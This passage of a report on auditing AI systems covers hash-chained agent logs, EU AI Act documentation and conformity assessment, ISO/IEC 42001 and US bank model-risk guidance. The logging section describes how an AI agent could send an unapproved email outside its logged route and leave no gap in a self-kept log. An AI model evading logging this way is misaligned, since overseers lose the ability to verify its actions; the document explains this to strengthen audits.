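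An auditor should also ask the team to rerun an old result. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tried this with 40 cases that looked suitable, and only three ran to the end with consistent results. The others failed mostly because of missing files, missing software or code errors.

### Evidence that software collects

Software can collect much of this evidence during training and testing. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues built a tool that does this and writes the results in OSCAL, a format that the US standards agency NIST developed for security controls. They added 16 fields for AI, one of which determines whether the tool logs a failure, issues a warning or halts the work. An auditor's own software can then read the results of every training run, so the auditor does not have to pick a few reports. The evidence is also more recent than in manual reports, where Ugarte and colleagues write that it is often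 six months old by the time an auditor asks for it.

Someone still has to read the results carefully. In the credit-scoring trial, the training data failed the check on age before the developers trained a model. They then reweighted the data to correct for sex, which reduced the gap between men and women in the model's predictions to 1.2 percentage points but left the age problem in place. An auditor who saw only "bias mitigation applied" might have closed the failed age check by mistake. An automatic pass, like a manual one, can also depend on an input that nobody listed.

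### Tamper-evident logs and missing actions

Logs matter most for AI agents, which can send emails or change files without a person watching. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers record an agent's inputs, tool use, outcomes and reasoning, and that companies using agents protect the logs against tampering. Each entry also needs enough detail for an auditor to reconstruct what happened. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that falls short because it records a database request but omits the query and the data returned.

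The usual protection against tampering is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint calculated from its content and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone later edits entry 40, its fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one used to calculate entry 41's, so the check fails from there onwards. Checking is fast: Khan and K S's prototype verified about 126,000 entries a second. A person who controls the whole log could still recalculate every fingerprint after the edit, so somebody outside the team should hold a copy of the latest one.

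A hash chain protects only what someone wrote into it. If an agent sends an email and nothing records it, the next entry still links to the previous one, so the chain shows no gap. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) points out that a chain also verifies after losing its newest entries, because the remaining links are intact. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. In an experiment that Zhao cites, a hash chain over a log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

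Zhao illustrates the problem with an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends with an attachment. The agent's log shows three such emails and passes every check, but the firm's mail server shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged route, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. An auditor who had only the log could not have noticed the discrepancy, because an agent that sent an unapproved email and omitted it would leave the same log as one that never sent it.

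A claim that an agent sends emails only with approval is easier to contradict than to support. One email without an approval contradicts it, provided the record of approvals is complete. To support it, the auditor needs a record of every email that the agent does not control, and must compare it with the record of approvals in both directions. A company can also design the system so that an action cannot go ahead until the log has stored it. Some published designs instead let the action proceed when logging fails. This keeps the service running during a fault, but can leave actions unrecorded when the record may matter most.

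Where no complete second record exists, an auditor can sometimes estimate the number of missing actions from several incomplete ones. Suppose one log contains 80 actions, another contains 60, and 48 appear in both. The second log recorded 60 percent of the actions in the first. If it recorded the same share of all actions, there were 60 / 0.60 = 100 in total. The two logs together contain 92 different actions, so about eight are missing from both.

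Theodoro tested a version of this method on a live system while repeatedly shutting down the programs that forward log entries. The estimated range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs had integrity problems, and counting them as failures lowers the success rate to 89.7 percent, just under the 90 percent target. The method also needed a record of the system's final state, without which the range contained the true number in only 10 runs. In simulations, the method failed when the logs were more likely to lose the kinds of action that the final state did not reveal. When the loss rate for those actions was a fifth higher, the range was barely wider but contained the true number only 18.7 percent of the time. Because an auditor cannot detect this error from the estimate, they have to examine how the logs work before relying on it.

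## What EU law requires developers to document

The EU's AI Act will make many of these records compulsory for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The Act came into force in August 2024, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it from 27 July 2026. The amendment kept most of the documentation requirements but postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. In the amendment's preamble, the European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment procedures.

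### Who has to keep the file

Most of the duties in the amended AI Act fall on the provider, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. A company that builds a CV-screening tool for its own recruiters is both.

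An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act because it is a product that needs a third-party check under EU product law, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. A system with a listed use can be exempt if it does not materially influence decisions, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. A program that converts CVs into a common format might qualify for this exemption, but a tool that scores CVs would not if recruiters read only the CVs with high scores.

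### The technical file, item by item

The provider must write the technical documentation before launch and keep it up to date. The documentation must show, in enough detail for an authority to check, that the system meets the Act's requirements. The table follows the nine items in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, with invented entries for the CV tool.

| Item | What the provider must describe | What the file might say |
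|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Purpose, version, links to other software, user interface, instructions | "Version 4.2 ranks applications for warehouse jobs, written in English or German" |
| 2. Design and development | Methods, bought-in models, design choices, data, human oversight, planned changes, tests, cybersecurity | "The tool predicts managers' past hiring decisions, using applications from 2019 to 2025" |
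| 3. Operation and limits | Accuracy overall and for particular groups, foreseeable harm, human oversight | "The pass rate was 2.4 points lower for women. We did not test applicants over 60" |
| 4. Metrics | Why the performance measures suit this system | "We compare selection rates because we cannot tell which rejected applicants were qualified" |
| 5. Risk management | How the provider finds and reduces risks | "Misread foreign diplomas: the product manager owns this risk and reviews it monthly" |
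| 6. Changes | Relevant changes during the system's life | "9 May: retrained to read foreign diplomas" |
| 7. Standards | Official standards applied, or the solutions used instead | "EN 18286 for quality management, and our own test plan for accuracy" |
| 8. Declaration of conformity | A copy of the declaration | The declaration itself |
| 9. Monitoring after sale | How the provider will follow performance in use | "Customers report pass rates each quarter, and a gap above three points triggers a new test" |

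Item 2 is the longest and requires reasons as well as facts. The provider must explain what the system optimises for, which assumptions the developers made about the people concerned, and which trade-offs they accepted. For the CV tool, an honest provider would have to say that "qualified" means "hired by a manager in the past". The provider must also describe any model it bought in and supply datasheets covering where the data came from and how the team selected, labelled and cleaned it.

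The same item requires an assessment of human oversight. A provider that relies on people rereading a sample of applications each week would have to explain why the sample is large enough. This could reveal before launch that most samples would include no wrongly rejected applicants.

Test reports need a date and the signature of the person responsible. This makes it harder to disown a result, but it would not have prevented the mix-up in which engineers tested the CV tool on 6 May and retrained it on 9 May under the same version number. Annex IV requires the system's version but not a fingerprint of the model, which a provider should add if it wants the documentation to withstand an audit.

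Item 4 requires the provider to justify its choice of metric. For a hiring tool, this includes the choice between equal selection rates and equal opportunity. The Act does not specify which to use, and Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. As with *capAI*, a provider could therefore complete the file under either definition.

Providers cannot limit the intended purpose by wording the file narrowly, because the Act's definition also covers sales material and promotional statements. If the file mentions only warehouse jobs but a brochure offers the tool for choosing managers, the provider has to show that the tool is suitable for both.

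To report results for particular groups, the provider may need data on ethnicity or health, to which EU data protection law gives extra protection. The Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias. According to its preamble, the amendment extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems, where the processing is strictly necessary and subject to safeguards. Even with this permission, an employer that never asked applicants about their ethnicity cannot compare pass rates by ethnicity.

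Small and medium-sized firms may present the nine items on a simplified form, and the amendment extends this option to firms that have just outgrown that category. The European Commission's *Article 11*, an online text that includes the amendment, requires the Commission to create the form but sets no deadline. The Commission does not appear to have published it by early December 2026, so a small vendor preparing its file now has to work from the full list. The form will cover the same items, so it can reduce a vendor's writing more than its testing.

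### What customers and authorities can see

The provider must keep the technical file available to national authorities and give it to an outside assessor if one is involved. It must also give customers instructions for use. Under Article 13, these must state the intended purpose, the tested level of accuracy, known circumstances that could cause harm, the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. They must also include performance for particular groups "when appropriate". This is probably appropriate for any hiring tool, but a vendor with poor results for a group has an incentive to argue otherwise.

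None of these documentation rules entitles a rejected applicant to a copy of the file. The applicant has to rely on an authority to request it, or on the employer to read the instructions carefully and pass on the relevant information.

### Logs and retention periods

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, monitor the system after sale and follow its operation. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, the logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it.

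The Act has no corresponding list for hiring tools. If an auditor objects that a log omits the model version, the provider can answer that the Act does not mention it.

Providers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. They must keep the technical file, the quality management documents and the declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on the market. If a job applicant complains after eight months, the provider may therefore still have the test reports but have deleted the record of the decision. Because the retention period has to suit the purpose, a vendor of hiring tools would be wise to keep logs for at least as long as applicants can bring a claim, provided data protection law allows it.

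### The quality management system

Besides the technical file, which describes one product, developers must document a quality management system that sets out how the company works. Article 17 requires written policies, procedures and instructions on 13 subjects, including design control, data management, risk management, incident reporting, record-keeping, the responsibilities of managers and staff, and testing before, during and after development.

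For the CV tool, the file would contain the result of the 6 May test, and the quality management system would contain a rule against releasing a retrained model without repeating the test. After the mix-up, an auditor would want to know whether such a rule existed, who was supposed to enforce it and why the release went ahead anyway.

A smaller company may have a simpler quality system, as long as it is rigorous enough to ensure the product complies. A provider that already runs a quality system under other EU law, as medical device makers do, may add the AI requirements to it. Banks can largely rely on their existing governance rules, but still need the parts on risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting.

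The 13 subjects listed in Article 17 do not include internal audit. A provider must establish procedures for quality control and assurance, but the article does not expressly require people who did not build the tool to check whether staff follow those procedures. A company could therefore formally meet the listed requirements by having engineers review their own work.

### Conformity assessment

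Before selling or using a high-risk system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. Who does the assessment depends on the kind of system.

| AI system | Who assesses it | Outside checks after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool, or another Annex III system outside biometrics | The provider | None in this procedure |
| Biometric system that fully follows the official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | Periodic audits if it chooses the notified body |
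| Other biometric systems | A notified body | Periodic audits |
| AI in a regulated product | Depends on the product law | Depends on the product law, with added rules for AI |

The CV tool goes through internal control. The provider checks its quality management system against Article 17, examines the technical file against the Act's requirements, and confirms that the development process and the monitoring plan match the file. It then draws up the declaration of conformity, accepting responsibility for the system's compliance, attaches the CE marking, and completes any required registration. No outsider has to approve the result. The procedure also does not require the people doing the checks inside the company to be independent, so it need not amount to an internal audit.

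A notified body is an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out such assessments. The European Commission's *Annex VII* describes its role. The provider submits the technical file and the quality management documents, and declares that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which makes it harder to seek out a lenient one. The body examines both sets of documents and, where relevant, gets full access to the training and test data. It can demand more evidence or more tests, and must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's.

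The notified body may examine the trained model and its parameters only if it gives reasons and has exhausted all other reasonable ways of verifying compliance. This restriction protects trade secrets, but it also means assessors will usually judge the model by its documents, data and test results.

If the system passes, the body issues a certificate, which for systems in Annex III lasts no more than four years before reassessment. If the training data fall short of the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the body periodically audits the quality management system, can visit the premises where the provider develops the system, and may repeat tests. For biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority replaces the private assessor.

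### Changes and incidents after the sale

The provider must collect and review experience from the system's use to notice when something needs correcting. If it has reason to think the system no longer complies, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and to inform distributors and, where applicable, customers.

The quality management system must include a procedure for reporting serious incidents. The Act's definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could therefore be a serious incident.

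A provider must carry out a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that it did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Selling the CV tool to screen managers as well as warehouse staff would alter its purpose. Retraining it to read foreign diplomas is a less clear case because it might not affect compliance, and the provider has to test the new model to find out.

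If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in the original file do not count as substantial modifications. An auditor could check those changes against a narrow plan that limits how much each pass rate may move, but not against a plan to "improve performance over time".

### The dispute over self-assessment

In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, published in July 2026, Jacobs and colleagues criticise the reliance on internal control. They accept that internal control examines the organisation as well as the product, but object that it does so only once, with no outsider involved and no equivalent of the notified body's periodic audits. A single inspection reveals little about a system whose behaviour changes or that nobody can fully predict, and it cannot show whether a company follows its own procedures a year later.

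If the provider of the retrained CV tool worked with a notified body, it would have to report any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body would decide whether the change required a new assessment. Under internal control, the company that wants to release the new model also decides whether the change is substantial. The CV tool is not subject to periodic audits, which could compare the change record with the test dates.

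In its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission favoured self-assessment partly because the field was innovative and expertise in auditing it was only beginning to develop. If every vendor of hiring software needed a certificate, a few inexperienced assessors could delay useful products and still miss faults. Providers also know their systems better than outsiders do and can test them throughout development. Authorities can still supervise providers, because Article 16 requires them to demonstrate compliance upon a reasoned request.

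As critics of the Act have pointed out, notified bodies have their own conflict of interest because they work under contract for the companies they assess. Jacobs and colleagues also have an institutional stake because they work for Germany's national accreditation body, which assesses whether organisations are competent to carry out such checks, although their article does not necessarily represent the body's views. Their point about periodic checks still holds, because the internal control procedure includes no substitute for those checks.

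Whether self-assessment is good enough depends largely on how often authorities ask for files and how well they can understand them. Nobody has evidence on this yet, since the duties do not start until December 2027. The Commission can later extend all or part of the notified-body procedure to other systems in Annex III. When deciding, it must consider how well internal control has protected people and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The Commission might address the main criticism at a lower cost by requiring periodic audits of hiring tools but no certificate before launch, if its power to apply parts of the procedure allows this.

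### Regulated products

Jacobs and colleagues note that, for AI in regulated products, the Act borrows its assessment procedures from older product laws, many of which lawmakers wrote without AI in mind. Some of these procedures examine the product but not the company's quality management. The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendment would have fixed this, but it would also have allowed some assessments to examine the company without testing the AI system. The final text of Article 43 appears to require both checks.

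Another gap is in which products count as high-risk. A safety component falls under the rules only if product law requires an outside assessment of the product, and most custom-made medical devices are exempt from such assessments, even in high-risk classes. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions where a mistake could kill the patient. An exemption in a different law could let its maker avoid the AI Act's documentation duties.

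The amendment also removed machinery from the high-risk rules that apply directly. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to detect the driver's colleague. Without adequate records, neither the driver nor a safety representative could tell whether the sensors or the training data caused the failure. The Commission has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into the separate machinery law. Manufacturers can follow AI standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that a standard cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

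### The state of the harmonised standards

The Act often requires something "appropriate" without giving a number or a test method. Harmonised standards are supposed to provide that detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes them as translations of legal requirements into technical specifications, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity applies only after the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A certificate for an international standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 does not create the presumption by itself.

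Providers may use methods other than the standards, but they must explain them in item 7 of the technical file. When standards are late, companies have more to write and less certainty that an authority will accept it. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and according to the European Parliament, the standards organisations missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025.

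CEN and CENELEC then shortened the procedure by allowing a standard to skip the final vote if its public consultation has a positive result (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They deal with comments from the consultation in the next version. This saves time, but a company may have to start work under a standard whose drafters already know of objections to it.

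The quality management standard, EN 18286, is the first to be ready. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Providers can use it to design the procedures that Article 17 requires, but a company with excellent procedures can still build an inaccurate tool. The standards for other requirements, such as risk management and data quality, are not finished. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists 35 AI standards under development.

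The delay matters most for biometric systems. Their providers can choose internal control only if they follow harmonised standards, or common specifications written by the Commission, for the requirements on the system itself. EN 18286 covers quality management, not those requirements. The Commission may write common specifications if the standards organisations miss their deadline and it does not expect a suitable standard within a reasonable time. If the other standards are still missing in December 2027 and the Commission has not issued common specifications, providers of biometric systems will need a notified body.

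Even after the standards are finished, providers will have to make some of the hardest decisions themselves. *AI Risk Management*, a page about the draft risk standard from the German standards institute DIN, explains that providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk but that the standard does not specify acceptable levels. The vendor of the CV tool would still have to choose and defend the three-percentage-point limit.

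The drafting process is also controversial, because choices about measurement can affect the rights of people who rarely sit on technical committees. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

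### General-purpose models

Different duties have applied since August 2025 to providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models that other companies build into their products. Article 53 requires these providers to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, maintain a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

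Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)* reproduces the list of what the documentation must contain, as appropriate to the model's size and risk. The provider must describe the tasks the model should perform and the kinds of system that can include it. The provider must also describe the architecture, the number of parameters, the training process and its main design choices, the source and selection of the data, the computing power used and the energy consumed. Providers of models with systemic risk must add their evaluation results and describe any adversarial testing.

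The Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they meet these duties, includes a standard documentation form. The form marks which information is for the Commission's AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. A vendor that builds its CV tool on a language model can therefore learn about the model's intended uses and technical limits, but it does not get everything that a regulator can request. This is a problem for the vendor's own technical file, because Annex IV requires the vendor to explain how it used the bought-in model. If the model's provider does not disclose whose judgements shaped the training, the vendor should record the gap and test the finished tool more thoroughly.

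The Code also has safety and security commitments, including one on who in the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines that commitment. Only harmonised standards, not the Code, can create a presumption of conformity. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models as of October 2026.

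### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the rules that already applied, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported. Later that month, the Commission sent several providers of general-purpose models requests for information about model security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, according to *The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier* (Heaton, 2026), a commentary by a British technology adviser. These questions go beyond whether a company has filled in a form, but a request only starts an inquiry and does not imply a violation.

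The Commission has also drafted rules for evaluating models itself, and access to a model would let it test a provider's claims directly. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that a decision demanding access would have to specify the technical means, the components and the conditions of access. The draft also covers the selection of independent experts and the safeguards for companies facing fines.

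Authorities cannot yet use the high-risk rules to demand an Annex IV file from the vendor of a hiring tool. But a customer can already ask for equivalent information in the purchase contract, which gives the vendor a reason to start writing the documentation now.

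## Management standards and professional frameworks for auditing AI

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, expressly requires internal audits, while Article 17 of the EU's AI Act does not. Companies that adopt the standard can also ask an outside body to certify them. The other main frameworks, all American, are a general risk framework, two guides for auditors, and guidance for banks. None of them sets a level of bias at which a model fails, so a company has to choose its own limit.

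### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

ISO/IEC's standard *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) contains requirements for organisations rather than for models. It is intended for organisations of any size that provide or use products or services containing AI. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements, and an annex lists 38 controls.

A US bank might, for example, use a machine-learning model to estimate how likely home-loan applicants are to default. Under clause 5, top management must adopt an AI policy that commits the bank to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement. The bank then sets objectives, measurable where practicable. One objective might be to keep approval rates for men and women within four percentage points of each other unless the credit committee accepts a larger gap in writing.

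Clause 6 requires a risk assessment, which covers consequences for the bank and other people, and an impact assessment, which covers consequences for individuals, groups and society. The bank must consider the impact assessment when it assesses risks. Otherwise, a fault that led the bank to reject creditworthy applicants from a small group might rank near the bottom of its list of risks, because it would cost the bank little.

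The bank next chooses its controls and compares them with the 38 in the annex to check that it has not missed any it needs. It records the outcome in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives the reasons for including or excluding each one. Auditors benefit from reading the exclusions first. A bank that buys all its models might reasonably exclude some development controls, but not if its own engineers retrain those models.

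Clause 7.5 covers "documented information", ISO's term for documents and records. The bank must keep the documents the standard requires and any others it needs to run the system effectively. Each document needs an identifier, such as a title and date, and someone must review and approve it. The bank must also control versions, access, storage and disposal. The standard doesn't prescribe a format or length, so a small lender can keep much less documentation than a large bank.

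Clause 9.2 requires the bank to run internal audits at planned intervals to check whether the management system meets the standard and the bank's own rules, and whether staff follow it. The bank must choose auditors who can be objective and impartial, and must keep evidence of the audit programme and its results. Top management then reviews the whole system under clause 9.3, using the audit results, monitoring data and the progress of earlier corrections.

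### One finding, from discovery to closure

Suppose the bank's procedure requires comparing approval rates for men and women after every retraining, before the new version goes live. An internal auditor takes the list of retrainings from the release software, since a list from the development team might leave some out. There were seven in the past year, and the auditor finds comparison reports for five.

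This is a nonconformity, ISO's term for a failure to meet a requirement. The auditor records the requirement, the evidence and the failure, which is that versions 3.4 and 3.7 went live without a comparison. Nobody yet knows whether either version treated women worse.

The team first corrects the immediate problem by running the missing comparisons. In version 3.4, the approval rates for men and women differed by 2.1 points. Version 3.7, which the bank still uses, approves 61.2 percent of men and 55.9 percent of women, a gap of 5.3 points.

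Clause 10.2 also requires the bank to look for the cause and for similar cases elsewhere. The release software requires an accuracy report but not a comparison of approval rates, and the engineer who used to remember the comparison has changed jobs. The bank changes the software to block any release without the comparison, because an email reminder would leave the cause in place. It also checks its refinancing model, which uses the same release software, and finds that a comparison is missing there too.

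In September, the auditor returns to check whether the change worked. All three versions released since the change have reports, but this is weak evidence because three releases can rule out only a failure rate above about 63 percent. The auditor therefore tries to release a dummy version without a report, and the software blocks it. The auditor closes the finding and keeps a record of the nonconformity, the actions and the results.

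The closed finding concerned missing tests, and the 5.3-point gap is a separate matter for the credit committee, which can have the model changed, withdraw it or accept the gap in writing. If the committee accepts the gap, the bank still complies with its own objective. An auditor should count such exceptions over time and report them to the management review, because the limit has no effect if the committee waives it every quarter.

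### What a certificate covers

ISO writes standards but leaves certification to independent bodies, which usually audit a company in two stages. They first read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready, then check whether staff follow the system in practice. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. The company must correct any major nonconformity before it gets the certificate, but an acceptable plan to correct a minor one can be enough. ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard from 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies.

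The bank could hold a valid certificate even though version 3.7 has a gap of 5.3 points. The certifier checks that the bank assesses its models and acts on the results, but does not certify the results themselves. The bank could also have set its limit at 15 points and stayed within it. Certifiers work from samples, so they may never have opened the file on the home-loan model. The certificate may also not cover that model, since its scope could be "development of customer-service chatbots".

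ISO/IEC (2023) lists "Demonstrate responsible use of AI" among the standard's benefits, but a certificate cannot establish this for any one model. A customer should therefore ask for the certificate's exact scope, the current statement of applicability and the test results for the product it is buying, and check that a recognised accreditation body has accredited the certifier. Certification does still involve an outside auditor every year, unlike the AI Act's internal control procedure.

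### The NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and applies to any sector. It divides AI risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the setting and the people affected, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers responding to risks in order of priority. The functions contain 72 subcategories, most of which describe an outcome. Under MEASURE 2.11, for example, an organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results.

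The NIST AI Risk Management Framework has no pass mark and NIST issues no certificates, so a bank could claim to meet MEASURE 2.11 with one page of documentation or two hundred. An auditor can use the framework as criteria only after the bank has decided which outcomes it will pursue and what evidence would show it has achieved them. The framework is more useful earlier, as a list of subjects that a new audit programme might otherwise miss.

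Version 1.0 of the NIST framework is under revision. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Version 1.0 lists fairness, with harmful biases managed, as a characteristic of trustworthy AI, and the revision might keep, reword or drop that item. A bank that wants to keep testing for bias should write the test into its own policy and cite the NIST framework by version, so that a revision does not change the bank's audit criteria unnoticed.

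### Two frameworks written for auditors

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its 2021 framework, *Artificial Intelligence: An Accountability Framework for Federal Agencies and Other Entities*, describes 31 practices on governance, data, performance and monitoring. It lists questions and audit procedures for each practice, so auditors can turn it into an audit plan with less work than the NIST framework requires.

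GAO covers bias in the data and bias in the system's results separately. Both checks are necessary. A bank can train a model on records that represent men and women equally well and still make unequal decisions, for instance because the model penalises career breaks. Approval rates can also be equal only because two faults in the data cancel out, and the next retraining may disturb that balance.

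The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) updated its AI Auditing Framework in 2024. The framework follows the institute's Three Lines Model, which divides responsibility for risk inside an organisation. In the bank, the lending team and the model's developers are the first line. Risk and compliance staff, including the people who validate models, are the second line. Internal audit is the third line and checks whether the first two do their work. The auditor who found the missing comparisons was checking a control that belonged to the first two lines.

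The framework is guidance, but the IIA's Global Internal Audit Standards bind auditors who claim to follow them. Under those standards, working papers must be complete enough for another competent person to repeat the work and reach the same results. For the March finding, the auditor would have to keep the list of seven retrainings, the date and method of extraction, and the five reports, not just a statement that two comparisons were missing.

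### US bank guidance after April 2026

Banks have the longest experience of checking statistical models. From 2011, they worked under the Federal Reserve's supervisory letter SR 11-7, which much writing on AI auditing still cites. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the letter on 17 April 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the same text. According to the law firm Orrick's alert *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the old guidance, so many internal procedures probably need new references.

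The agencies expect the new text to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes validation as checking whether a model's design makes sense, comparing its outputs with actual outcomes, and monitoring it as customers and markets change. The text also describes "effective challenge", or criticism by objective experts with enough standing in the bank to bring about changes. Internal audit evaluates whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow its policies, generally without repeating the validation.

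The 2011 letter called for documentation that would let someone unfamiliar with a model understand how it works. The 2026 text drops that detail and has one short paragraph on documentation, which describes adequate records as helpful for continuity and for fixing models. It also ties the quality of validation to the rigour of the review rather than to the reviewers' place in the organisation. A small team can therefore validate models without a separate department, but an auditor has to check more carefully whether the reviewers were free to object.

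The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. Suppose version 3.7 predicts that 3 percent of approved borrowers will default, and 3 percent of both the approved men and the approved women do. Comparing predictions with outcomes reveals no fault, although the approval gap between men and women exceeds the bank's limit. The comparison also leaves out every rejected applicant, because the bank never learns whether they would have repaid. A validator could treat the gap as a financial risk because it might lead to lawsuits, but the definition does not cover harm to applicants.

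The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance issues. Lending discrimination law is separate, so a bank that fully follows the new guidance can still violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

The agencies write that failing to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that stem from poorly managed model risk. An internal auditor can therefore hold the lending team to the guidance only if the bank adopts it as policy.

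### Generative AI and the OCC's new framework

The April guidance covers conventional machine-learning models but excludes generative AI and AI agents because regulators consider them new and fast-changing. The American Banker column *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) objected that this left bankers to resolve many concerns themselves, especially about agents. By June, regulators had begun to raise AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cited a Reuters story. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79 percent of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use.

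The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Since an executive order that autumn, the agency has used "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework has 16 components, including testing, documentation, and internal audit with independent challenge, and it covers uses including credit decisions.

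OCC (2026) suggests classifying a use by its possible consequences and by how much authority the bank gives the system, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may record, for each use, what the system is for, what it may not do, which data it can reach and when a person must step in. The law firm adds that the framework creates no enforceable requirements. A bank would still be unwise to ignore it, because examiners may raise the subjects it lists.

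One loan application can involve both the April guidance and the November framework. If a language model reads applicants' payslips and passes their income to the scoring model, the April guidance covers the scoring model and the November framework better fits the language model. The language model might misread payslips more often for people with several employers, and the scoring model would then reject them based on wrong figures. Each model could still pass its own review, so the bank also needs to test the two together.

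### Purpose, users, records and legal force

| Framework | Purpose | Main users | Records | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Run and improve an AI management system | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Policy, risk and impact assessments, statement of applicability, audits, reviews, corrective actions | Voluntary, unless a contract or law requires it |
| NIST framework | Help organisations manage AI risks | Any organisation | Depends on the outcomes it adopts | Voluntary |
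| GAO framework | Hold agencies and others accountable for their AI | Government auditors and agency managers | Evidence for each practice under review | None by itself. GAO can recommend changes but not order them |
| IIA framework | Help internal auditors plan and carry out AI audits | Internal auditors | Audit plan, working papers, findings, report | Guidance, used alongside standards that bind auditors who claim to follow them |
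| Federal Reserve guidance, shared with two other agencies | Limit financial harm from models | Mainly banks above $30 billion | Model inventory, validation and monitoring results, with no fixed format | Not enforceable, though the underlying banking law is |
| OCC framework | Help examiners assess banks' use of AI | OCC examiners | May include permitted uses, risk class, tests and incidents | No new requirements |

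### Bias in the home-loan model, framework by framework

The next table shows how the same six documents apply to the 5.3-point gap. The third column lists evidence the bank could reuse under at least one other framework.

| Framework | Where bias comes in | Evidence with several uses | Evidence particular to this framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Impact and risk assessments, then the controls that follow from them | Data records, approval rates by group, risk register | Statement of applicability, minutes of the management review |
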